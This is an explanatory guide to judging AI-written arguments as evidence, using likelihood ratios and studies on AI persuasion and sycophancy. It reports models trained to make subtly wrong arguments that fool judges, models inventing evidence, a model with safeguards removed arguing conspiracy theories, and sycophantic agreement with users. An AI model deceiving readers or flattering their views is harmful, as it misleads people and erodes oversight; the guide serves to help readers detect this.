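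The model's mistakes had become harder to find. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and passed the few tests that the judges wrote. The judges had not become lazier. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

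Training can also raise the detection rate. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained an OpenAI model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In the "helpful" role it was rewarded for correct solutions that a much smaller model accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that the smaller model accepted. As training went on, people with little time got better at judging the helpful solutions but worse at judging the sneaky ones, which came to contain a few subtle mistakes instead of many obvious ones. Kirchner and colleagues describe the human test of the sneaky solutions as potentially flawed.

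Readers may not notice that they are catching fewer errors. Workers in the experiment by Park and colleagues reported errors in 50% of the explanations written in hedged language and 41% of those in confident language, but they trusted the two about equally. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, had AI models add emotional language to fallacious arguments. Readers' scores for identifying the type of fallacy fell by 14.5%, and their accuracy in detecting whether there was a fallacy fell by 5.5%. Yet they rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing than the originals.

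Birnbaum argues that experts can currently treat being persuaded as fairly good evidence, which lets them take up strange new ideas that turn out to be right. The worry is that if an AI could persuade them of anything, they would have to become as hesitant as laypeople sensibly are, and intellectual progress could slow down. One reply was that this is true but irrelevant, because an AI that persuasive would have more expertise than any human, leaving no human experts.

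The reply assumes that persuasiveness and knowledge grow together. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the models became much better at winning approval but hardly any more accurate. Even if an AI knows more than every human expert, people still have to decide whether to believe it in each case. They would lose a useful check if the experts could no longer trust their own judgment of its arguments.

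### Why arguments matter only to limited reasoners

This section applies to readers who can miss a bad inference. The ideal reasoner of Bayesian theory never does, so failing to find a logical flaw can be evidence only to a limited reasoner, who treats their own verdict like a reading from an unreliable instrument.

Such a reasoner might still hope to handle persuaders in the standard Bayesian way, by working out what the persuader would have said if things were different. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, has proved that this can be impossible for any computer, even when the persuader never lies. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements from a speaker, and makes three assumptions about the listener's beliefs:

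1. For any list of statements that a computer program could produce, the listener gives some probability to the speaker working through that list.
2. The listener is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true. The speaker can choose what to reveal but cannot lie.
3. The listener's probabilities for a statement and its negation never add up to more than 1.

Demski showed that no computer program could calculate the beliefs of a listener who meets all three conditions. After hearing enough theorems of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, the listener may become more than 50% confident that the speaker is listing all of them. Since the speaker is honest, the listener must then give every theorem a probability above 50%, including those not yet heard. By the third condition, the listener must also give every statement that the axioms disprove a probability below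 50%. A program that calculated these beliefs could separate the provable statements from the disprovable ones, and logicians have proved that no program can do that.

One critic objected that the difficulty comes from having to reason now about everything the speaker will ever say, and has little to do with honesty or selection. Demski answered that the proof does need honesty, but agreed that, as research, the result would be better presented as one about learning in general. Either way, the result rules out an exact method that works for every possible speaker, but not rough estimates. Readers can also measure how often unsound arguments fool them, without a theory of how the persuader chose its words.

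### Measuring your own detection rate

Published averages are a poor guide to any one person. For one of the three trial reports, *Keep calm and carry on* gives the reviewers' average as 2.58 errors with a standard deviation of 1.9, so some found several times as many as others. A reader who wants to know their own rate can test themselves:

1. Ask a friend to collect questions that have settled answers which you don't know. They should be about as hard as the question you care about, and from the same field. For insect pain, they could be about the senses and nervous systems of animals.
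2. Have the friend tell an AI to write the strongest case it can for the true answer to half of the questions and for a false answer to the other half, then check that the cases for true answers are sound.
3. Read the cases in random order, without knowing which are which. Give each one the time and the tools that you gave the real case, and write down any flaw you find.
4. Work out how often you objected to the unsound cases, which is your estimate of d, and how often you objected to the sound ones. Subtract the second figure from 1 to get q1.

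A mistaken objection to an unsound case counts as a detection, because you would have rejected the case anyway. If some cases come from people, the friend should also hide who wrote each one. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), readers rated fallacious comments 1.47 points lower than sound ones when they had no information about the author. The gap was 1.28 points when the comments were labeled as AI-written, and only 0.42 when they were labeled as human-written.

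The number of cases needed depends on how well the reader does. This table gives 95% confidence intervals for d, calculated by Wilson's method, and the beliefs they lead to if q1 is 0.95:

| Unsound cases caught | Range for d | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 3% to 30% | 20% to 25% |
| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% | 36% to 75% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% | 42% to 68% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% | 45% to 64% |

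Twenty unsound cases are enough to show a reader that their judgment is poor. A reader who catches most of them needs about a hundred unsound cases, because the ratio depends on the share they miss, and a few misses give a poor estimate of that share. About twenty sound cases are enough, since q1 affects the result much less. It makes sense to start with twenty of each, which takes nearly seven hours at ten minutes per case, and to continue only if the first results are good.

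Even a long test will probably make the reader look better at finding flaws than they are. Someone who knows that half of the cases are unsound will read more suspiciously than usual. False answers to settled questions are also easier to expose, because the AI often has to make things up to defend them, whereas a case about insect pain can mislead using only real findings. The friend should not show the AI the results, because it could use them to learn which flaws the reader misses.

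The test can also show whether a different way of reading works better. Park and colleagues had AI models look for missing steps in explanations. The models found 31% of them when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, and they wrongly objected to 20% of the clean explanations either way. When told specifically to look for missing steps, they found 90% but objected to half of the clean explanations. Finding nothing was therefore 1.2 times as likely for a clean explanation as for a flawed one with the general question, 3.8 times with the list, and 5 times with the narrower instruction. But an objection was much weaker evidence of a real flaw with the narrower instruction than with the list. Park and colleagues did not test the list on people, so a reader who adopts one should measure their detection rate again while using it.

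## Testing whether the AI can argue the other side as well

Measuring a detection rate takes a helper and several hours. A reader can get a rougher idea of q0 in a few minutes by asking the same AI for the opposite case. The insect reader would do it like this:

1. Open a new session with the same model, with any memory of earlier chats switched off, and ask for the strongest case that farmed insects cannot feel pain. Apart from the conclusion, use the wording of the first request, and don't mention that a first case exists.
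2. Ask for the same length. If the first case went through five rounds of "make it stronger", give the second one five rounds too.
3. Toss a coin to decide which case to read first, and give both the same time and the same checks.
4. After each case, write down any flaw you found and how likely the conclusion would now seem to someone who had read nothing else.
5. If you can, have people with no stake in the answer do the reading. You have already been convinced once, and they haven't.

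The two conclusions must contradict each other exactly. "Crickets can feel pain" and "fly larvae cannot" could both be true, so good cases for both wouldn't show that the AI can argue either side of a question.

### Ties, gaps and refusals

In a tie, the reader finds both cases compelling. One of the two conclusions must be false, so the AI has written a compelling case for a false conclusion. The chance of a compelling case is q1 for the true side and q0 for the false side, so the chance of a tie is q1 times q0 whether or not farmed insects feel pain. The likelihood ratio of a tie is therefore 1, and the reader goes back to 20%, however impressive the first case was.

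This reasoning assumes that the two sides are equally easy to argue, apart from any advantage the true side has. But if the AI could always write a compelling case against insect pain, whether or not insects feel it, that case would be no evidence either way, and the AI's case for insect pain would keep whatever weight it had.

A clear gap means that the first case is compelling and the second is not. The ratio is then

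q1(1 − q0) / [q0(1 − q1)]

The table uses invented figures, with q1 fixed at 80%, and is based on the assumption that, given the truth, the two cases succeed or fail independently.

| q0 | Belief after the first case alone | Belief after a tie | Belief after a clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 20% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 40% | 33% | 20% | 60% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the AI fails one time in five whichever side is true, so any gap between the two cases is due to chance. A single bad draft can also produce a gap in the other rows, so a reader who sees one should ask for the weaker case again before relying on the gap.

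The result also helps a reader judge the next case from the same AI. Suppose the reader starts by treating every value of q0 from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One tie raises their average estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, and ties on ten similar questions raise it to 11/12. A single gap instead lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3, if the failed case was for the false side.

A refusal is harder to interpret. Some models may refuse to argue for a conclusion only when they would call it false if asked. For such a model, q0 is low because it seldom argues for falsehoods, and a refusal to argue against insect pain amounts to a free verdict (the answer an AI gives when nobody has told it which side to take). Other models may refuse because the topic is sensitive, so their refusals are no evidence about insect pain and q0 remains unknown.

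### How the test can mislead

The wording of the request can affect the result. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models to choose which side to defend on 145 questions, most of them moral dilemmas. When the prompt described a judge whose values clashed with the model's own view, the models often switched to the side the judge would favor. They rarely switched when the prompt left the judge out. The experiment tested which side models choose, and a model might still argue just as strongly for a side it is assigned. Even so, leaving your own opinion out of both requests is an easy precaution.

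Showing the first case to the second session is another mistake, because the AI will then write a rebuttal that goes unanswered. In debates where one model answered after reading the other's latest argument, Carro and colleagues found that the judge favored the second speaker in nearly every pairing of models.

The same experiments show that the judge's instructions matter. The models were more persuasive on the side they already believed, but when GPT-5 compared single arguments in pairs, it tended to rate those for the other side as clearer and more relevant. All the judges were AI models, so people might react differently. Still, someone asked which case is better written may choose a different one from someone asked what they now believe, and the reader wants to know about belief.

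A judge's own opinions can also affect the result. When Carro and colleagues repeated a question with different debaters, the judge chose the same answer between 78% and 86% of the time, and the researchers suspect the judge's prior views played a large part. A friend who thinks insect pain is absurd will probably prefer the case against it, whatever the AI wrote. With enough helpers, a reader can avoid this by giving each case to a different group and comparing how much each group's belief changes.

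Finally, the AI may argue the second case half-heartedly, hedging or conceding the main point halfway through. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, AI advisors failed to argue as instructed in 5.4% of conversations about false answers and 1.5% of those about true ones. A half-hearted case is therefore some evidence against its conclusion, but the model may have misread the request, so it makes sense to ask again first. Arguing back also helps. Advisors defending a false answer conceded in 11% of conversations with people who had disagreed with them at the start, compared with 2.6% with people who had agreed.

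### What researchers find when they know the answer

Researchers who know the right answer can compare how often an AI persuades people of true and false answers. Jones and colleagues found rates of 81% for true answers and 71% for false ones. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found a much wider gap in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their participants took a ten-question quiz for money while chatting with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, who also earned money for succeeding, the rates were 85% and 35%.

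Dividing Claude's two figures gives a ratio of 1.9, but this overstates how strongly its success indicates that the answer is right. Liu and colleagues counted everyone who ended up giving the assigned answer, including those who would have given it anyway. If 70% of people already knew the right answer (an invented figure), a persuader who said nothing would score 70% when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one, a ratio of 2.3 with no persuasion. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only conversations in which the advisor disagreed with the participant's first answer. Their ratio of 1.14 is the better guide for someone who has been persuaded to change their mind.

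### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran the largest version of the test with undecided people. In four experiments with 3,996 American adults, each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. The researchers randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI that argued either for the theory or against it. In the three experiments that matter here, the AI's instructions were identical except for the side it argued, and they allowed it to invent evidence for either side. Participants could send up to ten messages, typically sent four or five, and then rated the theory again.

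Study 1 had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from which the research organization FAR.AI had removed nearly all the safeguards. Average belief before the chat was 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. Study 2 repeated the experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o and 814 people. When told to argue for the theory, the model did so in 97% of conversations. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against. GPT-4o was almost equally persuasive on either side with this kind of listener.

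An AI fact-checker with access to the web classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. Yet participants in Study 1 rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, at 4.11 compared with 3.84 on a five-point scale. They also said they had learned more from the AI that argued for the theory, and found it less adversarial. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed less adversarial because people had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the AI was agreeing with them.

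One sentence in the paper contradicts this. According to that sentence, participants across all four studies rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations *higher* when it argued against the theory. The abstract, the discussion and the separate results for Studies 1 and 2 all report the opposite, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The same sentence also puts trust in AI 0.09 standard deviations higher after arguments against the theory, whereas Studies 1 and 2 each found a difference of that size in the opposite direction. The sentence may have the two groups reversed.

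If the separate results are right, small differences in how strong two cases seem don't indicate which conclusion is true. Someone who chose the side with the higher average rating in Study 1 would have chosen the conspiracy theories. But nobody in these studies compared two cases side by side, and doing so might reveal weaknesses that people miss when they read one case alone.

Hearing from a second AI helped. After the chat in Study 1, participants who had heard the case for a theory were told that the AI might have deceived them, and then talked to another AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In Study 4, both groups received this correction. It reversed the effect of arguments for the theories but left the effect of arguments against them in place. The second AI had instructions to find and correct falsehoods,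 so this was stricter than asking an AI for the best opposite case.

### When a very large change of mind counts for more

The averages hide a difference between the two sides. In Study 1, belief moved by 40 points or more in the AI's direction in 16% of conversations against a theory and only 7% of conversations for one. Study 4 found the same pattern with newer models. Because nearly all the theories were false, the first figure roughly describes arguments for the truth and the second arguments for a falsehood. Dividing them gives a likelihood ratio of 2.3 for "this conversation moved me by at least 40 points". (Costello and colleagues do not make this calculation.)

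For the insect reader, a ratio of 2.3 would raise belief from 20% to 36%, so a reader who jumped from 20% to 65% during a conversation should give up most of the increase. The other 84% of conversations against a theory and 93% of those for one moved people by less than 40 points or not at all. That gives a ratio of 0.9, which would lower the belief of a reader who moved that little from 20% to 18%.

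The rating scale may account for part of the 2.3 ratio, because participants started at 55 on average and so had more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could drop 40 points but could not gain 40. The researchers also looked for this difference only after seeing the data. And every argument for the truth in this study was an argument against a conspiracy theory. Such arguments may have advantages that an argument for insect pain would lack, such as the backing of official sources. A ratio between 1 and 2.3 seems a fair guess.

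In Study 4, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the chat and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against a theory, the share of people who would post against it rose by 22 percentage points. After hearing the case for one, the share who would post in favor rose by about 9 points with the most effective models, an increase that could be due to chance. So people who have been misled may hold back when their name is attached. But they may only be avoiding embarrassment, which would matter less on the insect question because neither side of it is especially embarrassing.

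### Models that refuse to argue for falsehoods

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and compared four models with their normal safeguards. The last two columns of the table, which are not from the paper, show how strongly the mere fact that a model argued for a conclusion when told to would support that conclusion. They assume that each model would argue for 99% of true conclusions when told to.

| Model | Argued for the theory as told | Share of its supporting claims that were false | Change in belief when told to argue for the theory | Likelihood ratio of arguing as told | Belief, starting from 20% |
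|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 | 1.02 | 20% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 | 1.05 | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 | 4.6 | 54% |

When instructed to argue for a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 argued *against* it in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. As a result, people came away believing the theories less. Grok 4 would have argued for almost any theory, whereas GPT-5.2 declined to argue for most of them. If GPT-5.2 is better than chance at spotting false theories, the ones it did argue for are more likely to be true, so its case for a conspiracy theory is worth more than the same words from Grok 4.

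The ratio of 4.6 does not depend much on the assumption that GPT-5.2 argues for 99% of true conclusions. If it argued for only 80% of them, the ratio would be 3.7 and the reader's belief would rise from 20% to 48%. The assumption matters much more when the model refuses to argue for a conclusion. Belief should then fall from 20% to 0.3% if the model refuses 1% of true conclusions, but only to 6% if it refuses 20% of them.

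A more serious worry is that GPT-5.2 may have reacted to the topic rather than to whether the theory was true. If it refuses to argue for true conspiracy theories as often as for false ones, its willingness to argue has a ratio of 1. Only about 2% of the theories in these studies were true, too few to tell whether it does. Topic or context may well matter, since GPT-5, an earlier model from the same company, never conceded when it defended false answers in a study by Jones and colleagues. They had told it that the participants had agreed to be deceived temporarily and would learn the truth afterwards, which may have made it more willing.

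Refusals are therefore most useful on subjects where models have safeguards. A model that won't argue that the moon landing was faked will probably still argue either side on whether insects feel pain, because both positions are respectable. A reader asking about insect pain should expect this of every model, and so should learn almost nothing from a model's willingness to argue both sides.

The models that complied also differed in which side they argued better. Gemini 3 Pro moved people 25.3 points when arguing against a theory and 16.1 when arguing for one, while Claude Opus 4.6 moved them 17.1 points when arguing against and 23.2 when arguing for. A reader should therefore test the model that wrote the case, since another model might argue one side better even if this one argues both equally well.

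Results for one version may not apply to the next. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 to argue persuasively for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control. Both refused 15% to 20% of the time, whereas earlier models had almost never refused. Claude Opus 4.6 came out after that test, and in Study 4 it still argued for 97% of the theories. The prompts and topics were different, so it may not have become more compliant, but you cannot assume that newer models refuse more. The developers have since released newer models, and running the test yourself is the surest way to find out how they behave on the exact question you care about.

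### Why a human opponent would not be a fair comparison

If you ask a knowledgeable person for the opposite case, the AI's case could beat theirs even if both sides were equally strong, because AI now persuades people more effectively than human experts do.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the proposals themselves, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the AI models moved opinion by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, professional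 canvassers by 6.9, and ordinary people by 4.7.

Coaching did not close the gap between the debaters and the AI. Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practicing against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. Afterward they moved opinion by 9.7 points, and their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two experiments was higher than the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years.

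The advantage seems to come from quantity. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. The two cases in the test should therefore be equally long. A reader whose only opposing case comes from a human can at least cut the AI's case to the same length.

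Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on policy opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. A reader who can wait before acting on an argument may find it much less persuasive by then.

None of this shows whether the AI could have argued the other side as well. Each persuader argued only for a fixed position on a policy, and most policy questions have no agreed right answer. The 13 points therefore measure only persuasive strength, and an AI that moved people 13 points toward any conclusion, true or false, would be useless as a guide. Discouragingly, Hackenburg and colleagues report that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

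## Asking for the AI's own verdict instead of a case

The reader can ask the AI what it would conclude instead of asking it to argue. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay "The Bottom Line" explains why this could help. In its example, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the boxes carry imperfect signs of which one, such as a blue stamp that is more common on boxes with diamonds. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner bids more, and the owner of box B wins. The arguer writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign in its favor and leaves out the rest. Another person, who only wants to know where the diamond is, lists all the signs on both boxes, weighs them, and then writes at the bottom that there is an 85% probability that box B contains it.

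The inquirer and the arguer both conclude that the diamond is in box B. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because different signs would have changed it. The arguer would have changed sides only if the other owner had paid more, so the arguer's conclusion is evidence about the bidding. The blue stamp is still evidence when the arguer mentions it, but the arguer's choice of side adds nothing to it.

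In the insect example, the reader decided the AI's conclusion in advance by asking it to argue that insects feel pain. If the reader only asks whether farmed insects can feel pain, the AI is free to answer either way, so its answer can depend on the evidence.

### What a free verdict is worth

The likelihood ratio now concerns the choice of side:

likelihood ratio = chance that the AI chooses this side if it is true / chance that it chooses this side if it is false

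With an assigned side, both chances are 100% and the ratio is 1. Suppose instead that a source is right on two thirds of comparable contested questions and is equally good at recognizing true and false claims. The ratio is then 2/3 divided by 1/3, or 2. A verdict that insects feel pain raises the reader's probability from 20% to 33%, and a verdict that they don't lowers it to 11%. A one-word answer from this source is stronger evidence than the compelling case from the very persuasive AI, which raised the probability only to 20.9%. The same reasoning applies to an AI that checks somebody else's case, provided it is free to agree.

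Overall accuracy is not quite enough to calculate the ratio. Suppose an AI answers 60 questions, and the correct answer to half of them is "yes". It says "yes" to 28 of those and to 18 of the others. It is right 40 times out of 60, still two thirds, but its "yes" has a ratio of 28/18, or about 1.6, and raises the reader's probability to 28%. Its rarer "no" is much stronger evidence and would lower the probability to 4%.

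Real models have shown this lean. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. On average, all three gave "yes" too high a probability. Spiro scored them by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, so a perfect forecaster would get 0 and one who always answered 50% would get 0.25. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.18, but they may have seen some of the outcomes in training. Without the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with extreme confidence, they scored between 0.21 and 0.25. A source that was always 67% confident in its answer and was right two thirds of the time would score 0.22, close to the best of the three. Two thirds may be too low for a current model, because these models are old and dropping those questions probably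 also removed some that they forecast correctly without having seen the outcome.

Insect pain is a harder subject for a track record. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, points out that a novice can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse simply by being there on the day. No such day will come for insect pain, so the reader has to judge the AI on other questions, which are probably easier. (Verdicts on moral questions have this problem in a worse form.)

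### What pushes the ratio back to 1

The more an AI's verdict depends on something other than the evidence, the less weight it carries. Suppose that, with probability s, something makes the AI answer "yes" whatever the truth, and that otherwise it judges from the evidence and is right two thirds of the time. It then says "yes" with probability s + (1 − s) × 2/3 if the claim is true and s + (1 − s) × 1/3 if it is false. The values of s in the table are invented.

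| Chance that "yes" was fixed in advance | Likelihood ratio of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 33% | 11% |
| 25% | 1.5 | 27% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.25 | 24% | 11% |
| 90% | 1.04 | 21% | 11% |

The last column doesn't change because the AI could only have answered "no" if its verdict was free. A "no" from an AI that had a reason to say "yes" is therefore as informative as a "no" from an AI that had no such reason.

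The most common reason an AI's verdict can be unreliable is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a 2025 measurement by Wang and colleagues, in which seven families of models agreed with a user's incorrect belief 64% of the time on average, and between 47% and 95% depending on the family. Even if such a model always agreed with correct beliefs, it would on average be at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as likely to agree with a correct belief as with an incorrect one. For the worst family, the limit is 1.05. If a reader has just been convinced by an argument and says so before asking what the AI thinks, the AI will mostly repeat the reader's opinion.

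Newer models still respond to the user's view, but less predictably. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. When the user said they had already settled on an option, models agreed that it was the better choice 24 percentage points more often on average, and agreement rose in 105 of the 106. Ending with "right?" made many recent models agree less. Compared with a neutral question, GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" and 48 points more often after "I've settled on it". Neither option was correct, so the wording alone caused these changes. A model that disagrees after "right?" therefore may not have weighed the evidence, and the 11% in the table would be too low.

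Models differ widely in how they respond to contested public questions. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 such questions. On public policy, three models adopted and amplified whatever position the user started with, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict.

Some deference to the user can be reasonable. If an entomologist says that crickets feel pain, an AI should probably take that into account. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) treats factual sycophancy as giving the user's view more weight than it deserves as evidence. But even if the AI gives the reader's opinion exactly the right weight, a reader who adjusts the 20% in response to the verdict counts that opinion twice, because the 20% already includes it.

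Batista and Griffiths prove a related result about evidence. In their model, a user forms a hypothesis from initial data and tells it to a chatbot, which supplies examples that fit the hypothesis instead of examples drawn from the world. The user takes them for ordinary evidence and applies Bayes' rule correctly. Averaged over all the hypotheses users might hold and all the examples they might see, the probability of each hypothesis stays exactly what it was before the conversation, but each user grows more and more confident in the hypothesis they started with.

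In one experiment, 557 people had to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 and saw further examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Of those who saw random even numbers, 29.5% found it. When GPT-5.1 chose the examples in its normal way, only 5.9% did, similar to the 8.4% when it was told to confirm people's guesses. The participants had asked for examples, not a verdict, but a reader who develops a theory of insect pain in conversation with an AI is in much the same position.

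### When an operator or the training has chosen the answer

The company that runs a chatbot, known as its operator, can give it instructions that users never see. A chatbot on a cricket farm's website, for example, might be told to reassure customers that crickets feel nothing. If it then said so, that would be weak evidence, but an answer that crickets do feel something would count as much as it would without the instructions. If the reader can't tell whether a chatbot has such instructions, s is the chance that it does. This is a good reason to ask on a service whose owner has no stake in the question.

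A developer may also train a model to give one particular answer on a sensitive subject, or none. Or the model may have absorbed an opinion from the text it learned from, and then its verdict is evidence only to the extent that people would have written something different if the truth were different. If water boiled at a different temperature, people would have written that down. But they might have written much the same things about crickets if crickets felt no pain, because a cricket's behavior might look the same either way. This may be the best reason to put the ratio for insect pain below 2.

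### Whether a case reveals what the model would have said

A reader who has only a case might hope to infer the AI's own verdict from how good the case is. The most direct test of this is an October 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, in which models argued for and against their own positions. They put 300 questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, asking each question five times and taking the most frequent answer as the model's own position. Then they reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145.

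In one set of debates, every pair of models argued both sides of each question at the same time, for three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. Overall, o3 scored +111, Claude Sonnet 4 +13, GPT-4o −35 and Gemini −88. All four had higher ratings when defending their own position than when opposing it. They also won more often when defending their own position in *consultancy*, where a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions.

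Much of this could be explained by Haiku's own opinions, which seem to have decided many of the debates. Most models would give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe. If Haiku tended to agree with the debaters, their own positions would win more often even if the arguments on both sides were equally good.

GPT-5, however, rated the arguments against the models' positions as higher in quality and better supported by evidence, without knowing what those positions were. A reader would therefore lean toward the model's own side if they judged by persuasiveness, but away from it if they judged by the quality of the writing.

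More recent evidence suggests that neither method works. *Advising or Convincing?* tested six models by telling them which side to argue. All six argued it at full strength, with no measurable trace of the side they would have taken themselves. That information was still present inside the models. In one that followed the user's politics almost perfectly, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity identified its own side with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Users of a commercial chatbot can't read its internal activity, so they have to ask for its verdict separately.

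### Why ten runs are not ten witnesses

If one freely chosen verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2, ten independent verdicts that agree would have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and would take the reader from 20% to 99.6%. Ten answers from the same model are not independent, so their agreement should move the reader much less.

Goldman shows why with two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. Their combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X's belief multiplied by a second ratio:

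chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is false

If Y is a blind follower of X, both chances are 100%, the second ratio is 1, and Y adds nothing. A follower who agrees with X 80% of the time, whether X is right or wrong, also adds nothing. *When experts disagree* (2006) objects that Goldman's principle does not hold in general and that his proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A human follower might add something by choosing well whom to follow. But a second run of the same model makes no such choice, and it will usually repeat any mistake the first run made.

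Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how often this happens with 15 small open models and 2.5 million estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation, ρ, of 0.906. The number of independent answers that N correlated ones are worth is

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

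Ten answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers, and so are thirty. The correlation between different models was 0.59, so answers from ten different models are worth about 1.6. Repeating a question still shows whether the verdict is stable. A "yes" in six runs out of ten is a much weaker verdict than a "yes" in every run.

Asking models from different developers helps only somewhat. In Spiro's forecasts, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. This overstates how much the models share mistakes, because Spiro subtracted the same outcome from every model's forecast. Three models that always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by looking only at multiple-choice questions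 that two models both got wrong. On one set of questions, pairs of the 71 models tested chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies, so they may not be better as independent checks.

### How to ask

1. Open a new session, with memory switched off, before asking for any arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), persuasion shifted GPT-5's stated beliefs up to 73% of the time. An AI that has just written a case for insect pain is a poor one to ask for a verdict.
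2. Ask a neutral question, such as "Can farmed insects feel pain?", and keep your own view out of it. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, found almost no sycophancy in answers to questions, and much more when the user stated the same idea as an opinion. Having the model turn the opinion into a question first worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic.
3. In another new session, reverse the wording: "Are farmed insects incapable of feeling pain?" The model tested in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) agreed with both of two opposite statements on seven topics, including whether cats or dogs are better.
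4. Ask for a probability first, and write it down before you read any explanation. Many models reason privately before answering, so this need not make the verdict a hasty one. The explanation that follows has its last line already written, so treat it as a case.
5. Do the same with models from two or three other developers.

Suppose an AI gives a 70% probability that insects feel pain when asked the first way, and a 50% probability that they don't when asked the second way. The second answer implies a 50% probability that they do, so the average is 60%, and the 20-point gap comes from the wording. If the gap is large enough to change which side the AI favors, the reader should treat the AI as having given no verdict.

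The reader can check how easily a model follows its user by opening two more sessions, stating an opinion in one and the opposite opinion in the other. *BASIL* (2025) measures sycophancy similarly, by comparing the probability a model gives before and after the user's opinion is added. In *SWAY* (2026), Bhalla and Gligorić had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in all six without making them ignore real evidence.

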